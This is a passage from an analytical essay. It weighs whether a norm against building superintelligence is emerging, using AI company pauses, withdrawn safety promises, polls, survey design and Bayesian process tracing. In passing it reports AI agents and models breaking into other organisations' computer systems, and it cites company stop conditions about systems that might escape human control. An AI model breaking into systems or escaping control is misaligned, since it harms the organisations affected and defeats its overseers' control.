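| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for one model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Partly |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new model to build the next | 14 days per model | To keep AI from improving itself too fast | Not easily |
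| Anthropic, evaluators | Control over what outsiders see and publish | Open-ended | Independent checks on safety | Partly |
| Meta, Muse | An earlier release | Months | Safety and security | Largely |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of a norm, because companies in any industry stop to repair a product that breaks into other people's computers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents. OpenAI's managers may well have felt a duty to stop, but they would probably have stopped even without one.

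The complaint OpenAI's leaders made afterwards is more informative. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the company was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They wanted shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not fall behind. Companies that share a norm can usually count on one another to follow it. OpenAI apparently could not, which suggests even the conduct norm was still only emerging among those it would bind.

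Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a company whose agents had just broken into another firm would pause 80 per cent of the time with no norm and 90 per cent of the time under a conduct norm. Its pause would be only about 1.1 times as likely under the norm. If a company with no recent incident would delay training 5 per cent of the time without a norm and 20 per cent with one, its delay would be four times as likely under the norm. Anthropic falls somewhere between the two cases, since its own models had got into other organisations' systems earlier in the year.

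How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay used up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. But Amodei had assured readers in September that at a slower pace "progress will still seem fast", and WPXI notes that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

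Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, published after Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, makes the sceptical case. Outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the debut. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in its 26 October prospectus, saying it wanted to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A company has a commercial reason to protect its most valuable asset even if no norm exists.

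The post still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to trust that the delay happened more than the explanation for it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that the delay cost the company nothing. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining a major set of indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy it, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors at least did not punish the delay. If they had rewarded it, the delay would have been profitable and would not count as costly compliance, although the reward might show that investors expect AI companies to be careful.

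The 14-day wait is harder to explain by self-interest. Each time Anthropic makes an advance, it gives up two weeks of help from its best model and gets no added protection against theft or lawsuits in return. But the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. Safety work is also exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. The rule is about how companies develop powerful AI, so it supports a conduct norm.

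Amodei may also be trying to create a norm by example, in which case Anthropic is acting as a norm entrepreneur, as Adamala did. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but thinks it doesn't always do so, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

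Entrepreneurs who follow their own rule show that they believe in it. Evidence that the rule binds other people has to come from an actor more like Eisenhower, who disliked a norm but still felt its pressure. Meta is the closest example. Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, yet he presented Meta's delay of Muse as to the company's credit. He seems to have thought that his audience wanted Meta to be cautious, whether or not he agreed with the campaign for caution. But Meta could also have delayed Muse because the model was not ready, and then described the delay in the way that sounded best.

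Tannenwald could tell these motives apart because she had the minutes of secret meetings, some of which stayed classified for over forty years. The equivalent for AI companies would be internal messages in which a manager proposed resuming training early and a colleague replied that other people would not accept it. The FTC's subpoenas and the lawsuit by eight state attorneys general may make some messages like this public.

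### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made a stronger commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and the promise did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

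Anthropic did nearly the opposite of giving something up to comply, because it dropped the rule when following it might have meant falling behind. The company published the new policy, so its managers evidently did not expect customers, staff or officials to punish them severely for it.

In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. Its November delay did not depend on rivals. This change could be a sign that the conduct norm grew stronger during 2026, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face. Even under the February policy, a company with a comfortable lead could delay briefly, but Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that he did not think Anthropic had such a lead. Still, the November delay covers a single model and lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, whereas its 2023 promise covered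 every future model.

### Nobody has given up the goal

No company that has announced a bid for superintelligence has abandoned it, and no government has renounced superintelligence for itself. All the sacrifices of 2026 concerned when or how a company would train or release a model. One reason is commercial. TechRadar notes that the value of these companies depends on investors expecting continued technological breakthroughs, so giving up the goal would cost them far more than a six-week delay.

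What the companies have offered instead are conditions under which they would stop.

| Company | Date | Stated condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | A careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model poses a catastrophic risk that the company cannot reduce |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | A system might escape human control |
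| OpenAI | November 2026 | Building superintelligence would mean surrendering humanity's control over its future |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | The company comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely |

OpenAI's oldest condition is the most unusual because it would benefit a rival. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Microsoft's condition comes from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of its AI division, who told Bloomberg that the company would not keep developing a system that had the potential to run away from it. He had announced Microsoft's superintelligence team a month earlier.

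A company gives something up under a condition like this only if the condition is met. In every case the company itself would decide whether that had happened, and its managers would have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to decide that it had not. The promises are therefore weak evidence of compliance with any norm, though they do show that companies think they should have an answer when asked what would make them stop. Anthropic's withdrawn promise is a reason to doubt how long the answers will last.

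Amodei refuses to go further on principle. He argues in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so he considers holding back a particular model part of building AI properly, and sees no need to stop building it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about how long safety would take. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project and one of Anthropic's sharper critics, he thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that they are serious. But even he would not have the United States hold back regardless of what others did. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing.

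States have given up comparable goals before. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as the latest military technology. Sweden did serious work towards a bomb before abandoning the idea in the 1960s. If a state with the chips, scientists and money to make a real attempt at superintelligence gave it up, that would be much stronger evidence for a prohibition norm than any pause so far. At present, the states with those resources are mainly the United States and China, and neither has offered to stop.

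## Surveys and experiments

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company delayed its next model out of duty or to improve its server security. Researchers can still survey people about their views, including people who have never had to justify, hide or give up anything. They can also change one detail of a question to see whether the answers change. But respondents don't have to give anything up to support a norm in a survey, and personal opinions alone don't amount to a norm.

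### Beliefs and expectations

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates three things that surveys often mix up. A personal normative belief is what someone thinks is right, an empirical expectation is what they think other people will do, and a normative expectation is what they think other people believe they ought to do. In her account, a social norm exists when enough members of a group prefer to follow a rule as long as they expect most others to follow it and to think that they should follow it too.

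Only the two expectations concern a shared norm. Eisenhower thought the rule against using atomic weapons was foolish, but he still faced a norm because he knew what others expected of him.

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final word on whether their wives worked. In private, 87 per cent of the men surveyed in Riyadh agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure. About a third of those told signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with about a quarter of the rest. A poll of personal beliefs alone would have missed the misperception that was holding many of these men back.

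Questions about expectations need care because people tend to assume that others think as they do. One solution is to pay for accurate answers. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) asked participants to rate how appropriate an act was and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. To earn the money, participants had to judge what the group thought, whatever their own views.

### The nuclear taboo as a survey question

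Tannenwald found the nuclear taboo in officials' records. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether the American public shared it. Their respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. If respondents had held a taboo, their preferences would not have depended so much on the odds of success. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other countries.

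Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a harsher scenario, modelled on the choice Truman faced in 1945. Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, the United States had invaded, and the invasion had stalled. Respondents chose between marching on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56 per cent preferred it, and when it would kill two million, 48 per cent did. When conventional bombs would kill the 100,000 civilians instead, 67 per cent preferred the bombing. The difference of about 11 points suggests that some Americans, but not many, object to nuclear weapons in particular.

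YouGov chose the samples for these experiments to resemble the American public. At most a few hundred people read each version, so small differences between versions mean little. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill later found a similar pattern in Britain, France and Israel. As Goddard and Larkin summarise it, people in these countries prefer conventional weapons if all else is equal and accept nuclear ones if they work better, but less readily as civilian deaths rise.

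Other researchers got different results by changing what respondents were thinking about. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in 2020, but also tested what people knew about international law and varied how they presented the choice. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrain American opinion. Other studies found less support for nuclear use when respondents read about its disadvantages. These results partly support the view that norms shape opinion, though the norm that Carpenter and Montgomery found protects civilians and is not a taboo on nuclear weapons themselves.

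It is unclear which design is more realistic. A survey that never mentions law or morality may understate the norm, because allies, lawyers and advisers would raise both with a real president. A survey that does mention them may prompt people to give the socially acceptable answer.

The larger problem is that these experiments measured the public's own preferences, and Tannenwald's argument does not depend on the public holding the taboo sincerely. Dulles gave world opinion as his reason for not using the bomb. If leaders expected outrage, that expectation could have restrained them even if the public would have approved, much as mistaken expectations restrained the Saudi husbands. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that most Americans hold the taboo than against the claim that officials felt bound by it. They also suggest that the norm could weaken quickly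 if leaders found out what the public would accept.

There is less evidence about officials. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and strategists played out crises. According to Goddard and Larkin, he found that the players worried about retaliation and about getting a reputation for warmongering. The worry about reputation is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, although the games put nobody's career or country at risk. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco have asked both members of the German parliament and ordinary Germans about nuclear weapons, so researchers can survey politicians on such matters.

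### Polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a poll on 19 October 2025, three days before its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the strict meaning of superintelligence. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that people disagreed about whether anyone should.

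The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. "Never" was the choice of 30 per cent of the whole sample, so roughly 34 per cent chose the conditional answer. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to go as fast as possible.

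The same respondents had less settled views than this suggests. Future of Life Institute researchers also found that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. At least 37 per cent therefore supported both, although a company cannot do both at once. Many respondents probably approved of anything that sounded cautious. Majorities also accepted scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI and human extinction as a good reason not to, which looks more like weighing consequences than like a taboo.

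Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes an earlier poll, funded by the company itself, about a pause on "developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations were stronger. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute tested its own campaign's demand by asking respondents to rate a principle that closely follows the wording of the *Statement*, including both conditions for lifting the prohibition (Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026)).

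The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June 2026 poll in which voters chose between pairs of policies. One option would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved them safe. Quinnipiac University polled Americans soon after the White House accord of 29 September and offered a choice of speeds. The results are in an Egyptian report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

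| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Favour or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never or not until proven safe |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree and the public supports it | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
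| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Build nothing smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 (El Balad) | US public | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% speed up |

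Support for the same temporary ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative offered was guardrails instead of no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the higher figure as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, although the pollsters made the guardrails more appealing by describing them as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The ban also covered any system stronger than existing ones, so some people who rejected it might accept a ban on superintelligence alone.

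The 82 per cent is harder to interpret. At least 48 per cent of the sample must have both agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control and preferred guardrails to the ban. These views are compatible if respondents thought of a demonstration of control as a kind of guardrail. The pollsters did not specify who would judge the demonstration, so the statement could express either a conduct norm or a conditional prohibition. Agreeing with a single statement is also easier than choosing between two policies, and some respondents agree with almost anything.

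Support for a pause seems to depend heavily on whether a poll offers a middle option. Two-thirds of Verasight's respondents favoured a pause when asked only about that, but fewer than a third of Quinnipiac's chose one when they could choose to slow down instead. The polls are more than a year apart and the questions differ in other ways, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. But the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), about a September poll, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

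Polls get steadier answers when they ask about pace. In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Another poll, published in October, put the figure at 64 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. These opinions fit a conduct norm, but most people who hold the prohibition norm would presumably give the same answers.

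The word "superintelligence" may also affect results. In February 2026 about a quarter of the Future of Life Institute's respondents were unsure whether to prohibit superintelligence, while 14 per cent were unsure whether humans must stay in control of AI, perhaps because some did not know the word. Since Trump's renaming, some respondents may take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on AI in general. To compare results from before and after September 2026, pollsters will have to define the term or describe the system without it.

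There is little evidence from outside the United States. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, 60 per cent favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release (Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*). The American results suggest that support for a ban might be lower if people could choose strict regulation instead. An international norm would need support in more than two countries, and a comparable survey in China would be the most valuable addition.

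A majority in a poll can't create a norm by itself, and legislators can adopt a norm that the public rejects. The British Parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s, when most of the public still wanted to keep it.

### Questions for officials and laboratory staff

These polls ask what respondents personally think should happen, but not what they believe others think or how others would judge a government or company that tried to build superintelligence. The closest question is from Bryson Gillette, which found that 67 per cent of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. This suggests that few people expect a prohibition to hold, but respondents may have been thinking of technical obstacles, and someone can expect a rule to fail and still believe that others endorse it.

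The polls also include few of the people the prohibition norm would have to bind, those who could build superintelligence or authorise it. Bryson Gillette reports separately on people who work in AI and machine learning, of whom 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. In any case, few people in an online panel work at a leading laboratory.

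Three questions would come closer to measuring normative expectations. Each assumes that respondents have first read the strict definition of superintelligence.

1. **For laboratory staff:** "Think of the technical staff at other leading AI laboratories. Out of every 100, how many believe that nobody should try to build superintelligence at present, however carefully?"
2. **For officials:** "Suppose your government announced that it would try to build superintelligence, under strict safety rules and with outside inspectors. Of the ten governments you deal with most, how many would condemn the decision?"
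3. **For both groups:** "Suppose a colleague you respect left to join a team that is trying to build superintelligence. Of your ten closest colleagues, how many would think less of this person?"

Researchers could check the accuracy of the answers to the first question by also asking the staff anonymously for their own views, and could pay a small prize for close guesses. Suppose that 60 per cent privately opposed any attempt, but that the average guess was 20 per cent. Most staff would then hold the same belief, but they would not yet share a norm, because they would underestimate how many of their colleagues agreed. Publishing the result might help to create one.

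For the second question, a random half of the officials would read about a programme with no safety rules or inspectors. If officials expected one government in ten to condemn the careful programme and six to condemn the reckless one, that would indicate a conduct norm. If they expected six and seven, it would indicate a prohibition norm, and one in both cases would suggest that there was no norm. With 100 officials in each half and a standard deviation of 3 governments, the standard error of the difference would be

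√(3²/100 + 3²/100) ≈ 0.42.

A difference of less than about 0.8 could therefore easily be chance, but nobody would need a large sample to distinguish one from six.

The third question needs a comparison too, because colleagues may look down on anyone who joins a rich technology company. Half of the respondents would read that the colleague had joined the same company to work on translation software. Only the extra disapproval of joining the superintelligence team would be evidence of stigma against building superintelligence.

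Staff might not answer honestly if they thought their employer could identify them. A list experiment gives them some protection. Half of them see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half do the same with those four plus "Nobody should try to build superintelligence". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent agree with the added statement, and no one has had to say which statements they chose. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

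Choosing the sample would be harder than writing the questions. Staff who signed the employees' letter asking for a slower pace would probably be more willing to reply than colleagues who ignored it, and officials with strong views might be the least free to share them. Researchers could reduce this bias by drawing names at random from staff lists and following up with people who did not reply, but they would need the laboratories and ministries to cooperate.

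## Which observations would show that no such norm is emerging

If the laboratories agreed to a survey and 60 per cent of their staff said that nobody should build superintelligence, a constructivist would probably say that a norm was emerging, but if only 5 per cent said so, she could say that the norm was still young. A sceptic could fairly ask her to state, before the survey, which result would show that no norm was emerging.

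The same complaint applies to other kinds of evidence. Researchers have treated excuses, secrecy and denial as signs of a norm. They have also treated compliance as a sign, along with violations that the violators explained. Finnemore and Sikkink even treat silence as a possible sign. In a footnote, they observe that the journal *International Organization* published only one article on gender or women in its first fifty years, and suggest that scholars may have internalized a norm that the subject did not belong there, so it didn't occur to anyone to write about it.

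If an observer counts speech and silence, openness and denial, and compliance and violation all as support for a norm, none of them is evidence that the norm exists, because the observer would have reached the same conclusion whatever happened.

### How constructivists can answer

An observation and its opposite can't both support the same claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company announcing a bid for superintelligence would respond in these proportions:

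| Response | If a prohibition norm is emerging | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Offers no reason | 25% | 80% |
| Claims an exception | 40% | 8% |
| Claims to meet the standard | 20% | 10% |
| Denies that it is making a bid | 15% | 2% |

The probabilities in each column add up to 100 per cent, so if the norm makes some responses more likely, it must make others less likely. A denial or an excuse is evidence for the norm, while a bare announcement is about three times as likely without the norm as with it. A constructivist who counts excuses as evidence for the norm must also count bare announcements as evidence against it.

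Speech and silence can each indicate a norm, but at different stages, so a researcher has to say beforehand which stage she thinks the norm has reached. Anyone who claims that a norm against superintelligence is only now emerging can't later treat silence as a sign that the norm has succeeded.

Finnemore and Sikkink ask for stricter methods than their footnote suggests. They contrast two writers on morality in foreign policy. The British historian E. H. Carr made claims about the moral views of "the ordinary man" but offered only anecdotes. David Lumsdaine, who studied foreign aid, worked out what he should find if other explanations were correct, then collected statistics and documents to decide between the explanations.

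A researcher studying a norm whose outcome is still unknown would have to write down her predictions, including whose behaviour counts, before looking at the evidence. Kratochwil and Ruggie's advice to watch how others respond to a breach only helps if she has already decided whose responses count. If she decides afterwards, she can nearly always find someone who objected.

An analyst also has to compare each sign with what she would expect if the cause were something else, such as marketing, fear of lawsuits or competition with China. More than one explanation can be true at once, since a company may pause partly out of duty and partly to protect its reputation.

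Finally, an observer needs a time limit, because without one she can always say that the norm has not emerged yet. A deadline for the norm's final success can be too strict, so it is better to set deadlines for early signs. In 1890, more than forty years after the Seneca Falls Convention, no country had yet given women the vote in national elections, and an observer who had allowed the campaign forty years would have wrongly concluded that it had failed. But there had already been early signs, as more than 70 British MPs had voted for women's suffrage in 1867 and the Territory of Wyoming had adopted it in 1869.

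### Four tests from detective work

Process tracing is a method political scientists use to study a single case closely. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts the evidence used in this method into four tests and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". In the story, a racehorse disappears from its stable one night, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with his skull shattered.

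A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. The dog in the stable did nothing during the night, so it probably knew whoever took the horse. That suggests Straker took it but doesn't prove it.

A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is rejected, but passing does little to confirm it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the main suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, had a possible murder weapon. Holmes might have cleared him if he had not had one, but having one does not prove him guilty.

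Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a hypothesis, while failing one only weakens it. Someone put opium in the stable boy's curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have done it. This clue nearly proves that the plot began in the household. It also clears Simpson, so the same clue can be a smoking gun for one hypothesis and a failed hoop test for another.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. Single clues rarely do this, but several together may. Holmes clears Simpson, and Straker could not have shattered his own skull, which leaves the horse. Several weaker clues fit the idea that it kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

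The table applies these tests to the claim that a prohibition norm is emerging.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | A lawmaker introduces a ban, or a poll finds a majority for one |
| Hoop | Still possible | Almost ruled out | When a capable newcomer announces a bid, someone with influence who is not part of the campaign objects to the goal |
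| Smoking gun | Almost proven | Somewhat less plausible | Minutes show that officials wanted to make a bid but gave up because other governments would condemn it |
| Doubly decisive | Almost proven, and rivals almost ruled out | Almost ruled out | Friendly governments condemn a careful, open bid by an ally |

The last row concerns allies because a rival government would probably condemn the bid whether or not a norm existed. If allies praised a careful bid, it would be almost impossible to argue that those governments share a prohibition norm, though they could still share a conduct norm.

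Most of the evidence on superintelligence, such as companies' claims to be careful, bills sponsored by legislators and survey support for bans, could exist with or without a norm. If nobody but the victims reacted to a serious security failure, that would be strong evidence against the conduct norm. Strong evidence for it would be a company that accepted a long and unprofitable delay because other developers expected it to, when it had suffered no incident and faced no legal duty, though the absence of such a case would not rule the norm out.

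Collier warns that the strength of a piece of evidence depends on what the researcher assumes. In his example from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Straker died from a savage blow, and Simpson, a suspect, was timid. If a timid man could never strike such a blow, Simpson fails a "hoop test" and is ruled out. If a timid man would only be unlikely to strike one, Simpson's timidity is a "straw in the wind", which is weak evidence that he is innocent. Similarly, the fact that no supplier has refused to work with AI companies almost rules out a prohibition norm only if some supplier would certainly have refused under one.

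All of these tests require good description first. Before she could show that the nuclear taboo restrained American leaders, Tannenwald had to establish that people were horrified by the atomic bombings, how widespread the horror was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. Collier suggests that she could also have counted horrified reactions over time. A researcher studying superintelligence could do this from now on by counting objections to bids to build it in the same newspapers, parliaments and professional bodies each December.

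### What to expect under each reading

Each of the three readings should lead an observer to expect something different from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | No norm is emerging | A conduct norm is emerging | A prohibition norm is emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Companies give no reasons, or only those that suit customers, investors and courts | Developers defend their safety record and criticise careless rivals | Developers explain why they should be trying at all, or deny that they are |
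| Naming and secrecy | Companies state the goal openly and hide only commercial secrets | Companies state the goal openly but are reluctant to admit security failures | Companies hide or rename the goal, especially in front of critics |
| Codification | Bills lapse, and officials rely on older laws | Several governments require tests, reports and inspections | Governments support bans on the goal, including at least one that could make a bid |
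| Sanctions | Victims complain, and everyone else carries on as before | Third parties punish recklessness but accept careful developers | Third parties punish careful bids too, and the partners that help them |
| Costly compliance | Pauses end when the practical problem or bad publicity does | Developers delay work without a recent incident, and meet a published standard before resuming | An actor that could make a bid gives up the goal |

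Some observations distinguish between the readings better than others. A company naming superintelligence as its goal fits both of the first two readings, so it doesn't help an observer choose between them. Sanctions are more useful because different people punish different things under each reading. Laws are less useful at first because they come late and often serve several purposes.

The "no norm" hypothesis in the first column also needs definite predictions, because no observation could refute it if it were only the default when evidence for a norm is weak.

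### Combining the signs

An observer can combine several weak signs with Bayes' rule. She starts with her prior, the odds she gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. She then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each sign, which is her estimate of how many times more probable the sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A smoking gun has a ratio far above one, a failed hoop test has a ratio close to zero, and a straw in the wind has a ratio near one.

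Suppose that she gives a prior of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a prohibition norm is emerging. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Over the next year she observes three things:

- Lawmakers from several parties support a ban on superintelligence. She thinks this is three times as likely if the norm is emerging.
- No supplier, investor or government refuses to deal with a company because it is trying to build superintelligence. She thinks this is only a quarter as likely if the norm is emerging.
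- The head of a leading company names a condition under which it would never build superintelligence. She thinks this is twice as likely if the norm is emerging.

Her new odds are

1/9 × 3 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/6,

which is a probability of 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. But the lawmakers and the company head may both have been reacting to the same alarming security failure. In that case, once she knows about the lawmakers, she should expect the company's statement whether or not a norm is emerging. The statement then adds nothing, and she should count the two signs once. With the ratio of 3 for both together, the odds are

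1/9 × 3 × 1/4 = 1/12,

or about 8 per cent. Counting the same alarm twice would have made her more confident in the norm when the evidence should have made her less confident. This is a real danger with the evidence from late 2026, because much of it followed the attack on Hugging Face.

An observation can also fit a hypothesis and still count against it. Suppose an observer initially gives 50 per cent to no norm, 40 per cent to a conduct norm and 10 per cent to a prohibition norm. A company then promises to be careful. She thinks the chance of such a promise is 60 per cent with no norm, 95 per cent under a conduct norm and 70 per cent under a prohibition norm, because some companies would then deny trying to build superintelligence instead. After the promise, her three probabilities are about 40, 51 and 9 per cent. The prohibition norm has become slightly less likely, even though she expected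 a promise under it, because the promise fits the conduct norm better.

Few scholars would trust such numbers to the nearest per cent. They are useful because an observer has to state her assumptions to produce them, so a critic can object to a particular ratio and see how much it matters.

### How many proposed norms fail

Counting the same three signs separately would raise a prior of 2 per cent to 3 per cent, and a prior of 30 per cent to 39 per cent. The prior therefore matters more than the evidence in this example, and it should depend on how often proposed norms succeed.

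Finnemore and Sikkink write that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, but they give no figure. Scholars also tend to write far more about norms that succeeded, such as the landmine ban, than about campaigns that never found a sponsor, so an observer who judged by well-known cases would probably overestimate a new norm's chances.

Charli Carpenter, who also worked on the Iran survey experiments, used focus groups of humanitarian practitioners to investigate why human rights organisations had paid little attention to the stigma faced by children born of wartime rape. She concluded in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007) that whether advocates take up an issue depends mostly on relations between issue networks, not on what happens within one of them. In later focus groups, reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners judging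 particular issues mentioned the nature of the issue and relations within their own network more often than the wider political context or the qualities of the campaigners.

Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) argues that campaigners need the support of gatekeepers such as the UN, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book describes how opponents of infant male circumcision failed to get that support. They lacked medical proof of harm that would have satisfied Amnesty, and the people they accused were parents. The World Health Organization was also promoting male circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV, and human rights groups considered female genital mutilation a much graver problem.

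According to the same review, gatekeepers prefer issues with an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and emotional appeal. A ban on superintelligence meets these criteria moderately well. The companies are easy to identify, but everyone would be a victim, and no one has been hurt yet. Campaigners can explain a ban in one sentence, but verifying it would be difficult. The ban also competes for attention with complaints about jobs, electricity prices and chatbots.

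Nobody has built a superintelligence, but that may be weak evidence that no norm against it is emerging. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter notes that campaigners set out to ban autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist, before depleted uranium munitions, which people already blamed for harming thousands.

An observer could reach a prior of 10 per cent by assuming that one proposed norm in five gains a gatekeeper's support, and that half of those start to influence governments or companies. Both fractions are guesses. She might choose a higher prior for superintelligence because legislators in London and Washington have already introduced bills to ban it, but then she can't count the same bills again as evidence.

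### A norm that stalled

The proposed norm against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, is the closest example of an AI norm that has neither succeeded nor been abandoned. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter traces the campaign to the roboticist Noel Sharkey and his colleagues, who began promoting a ban in 2007. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and states have discussed it at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade.

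The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons now has broad support. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). According to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), 130 countries want a legally binding agreement. That is two-thirds of all states, twice the share that Finnemore and Sikkink think a tipping point usually needs. Only about a dozen countries are opposed, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel.

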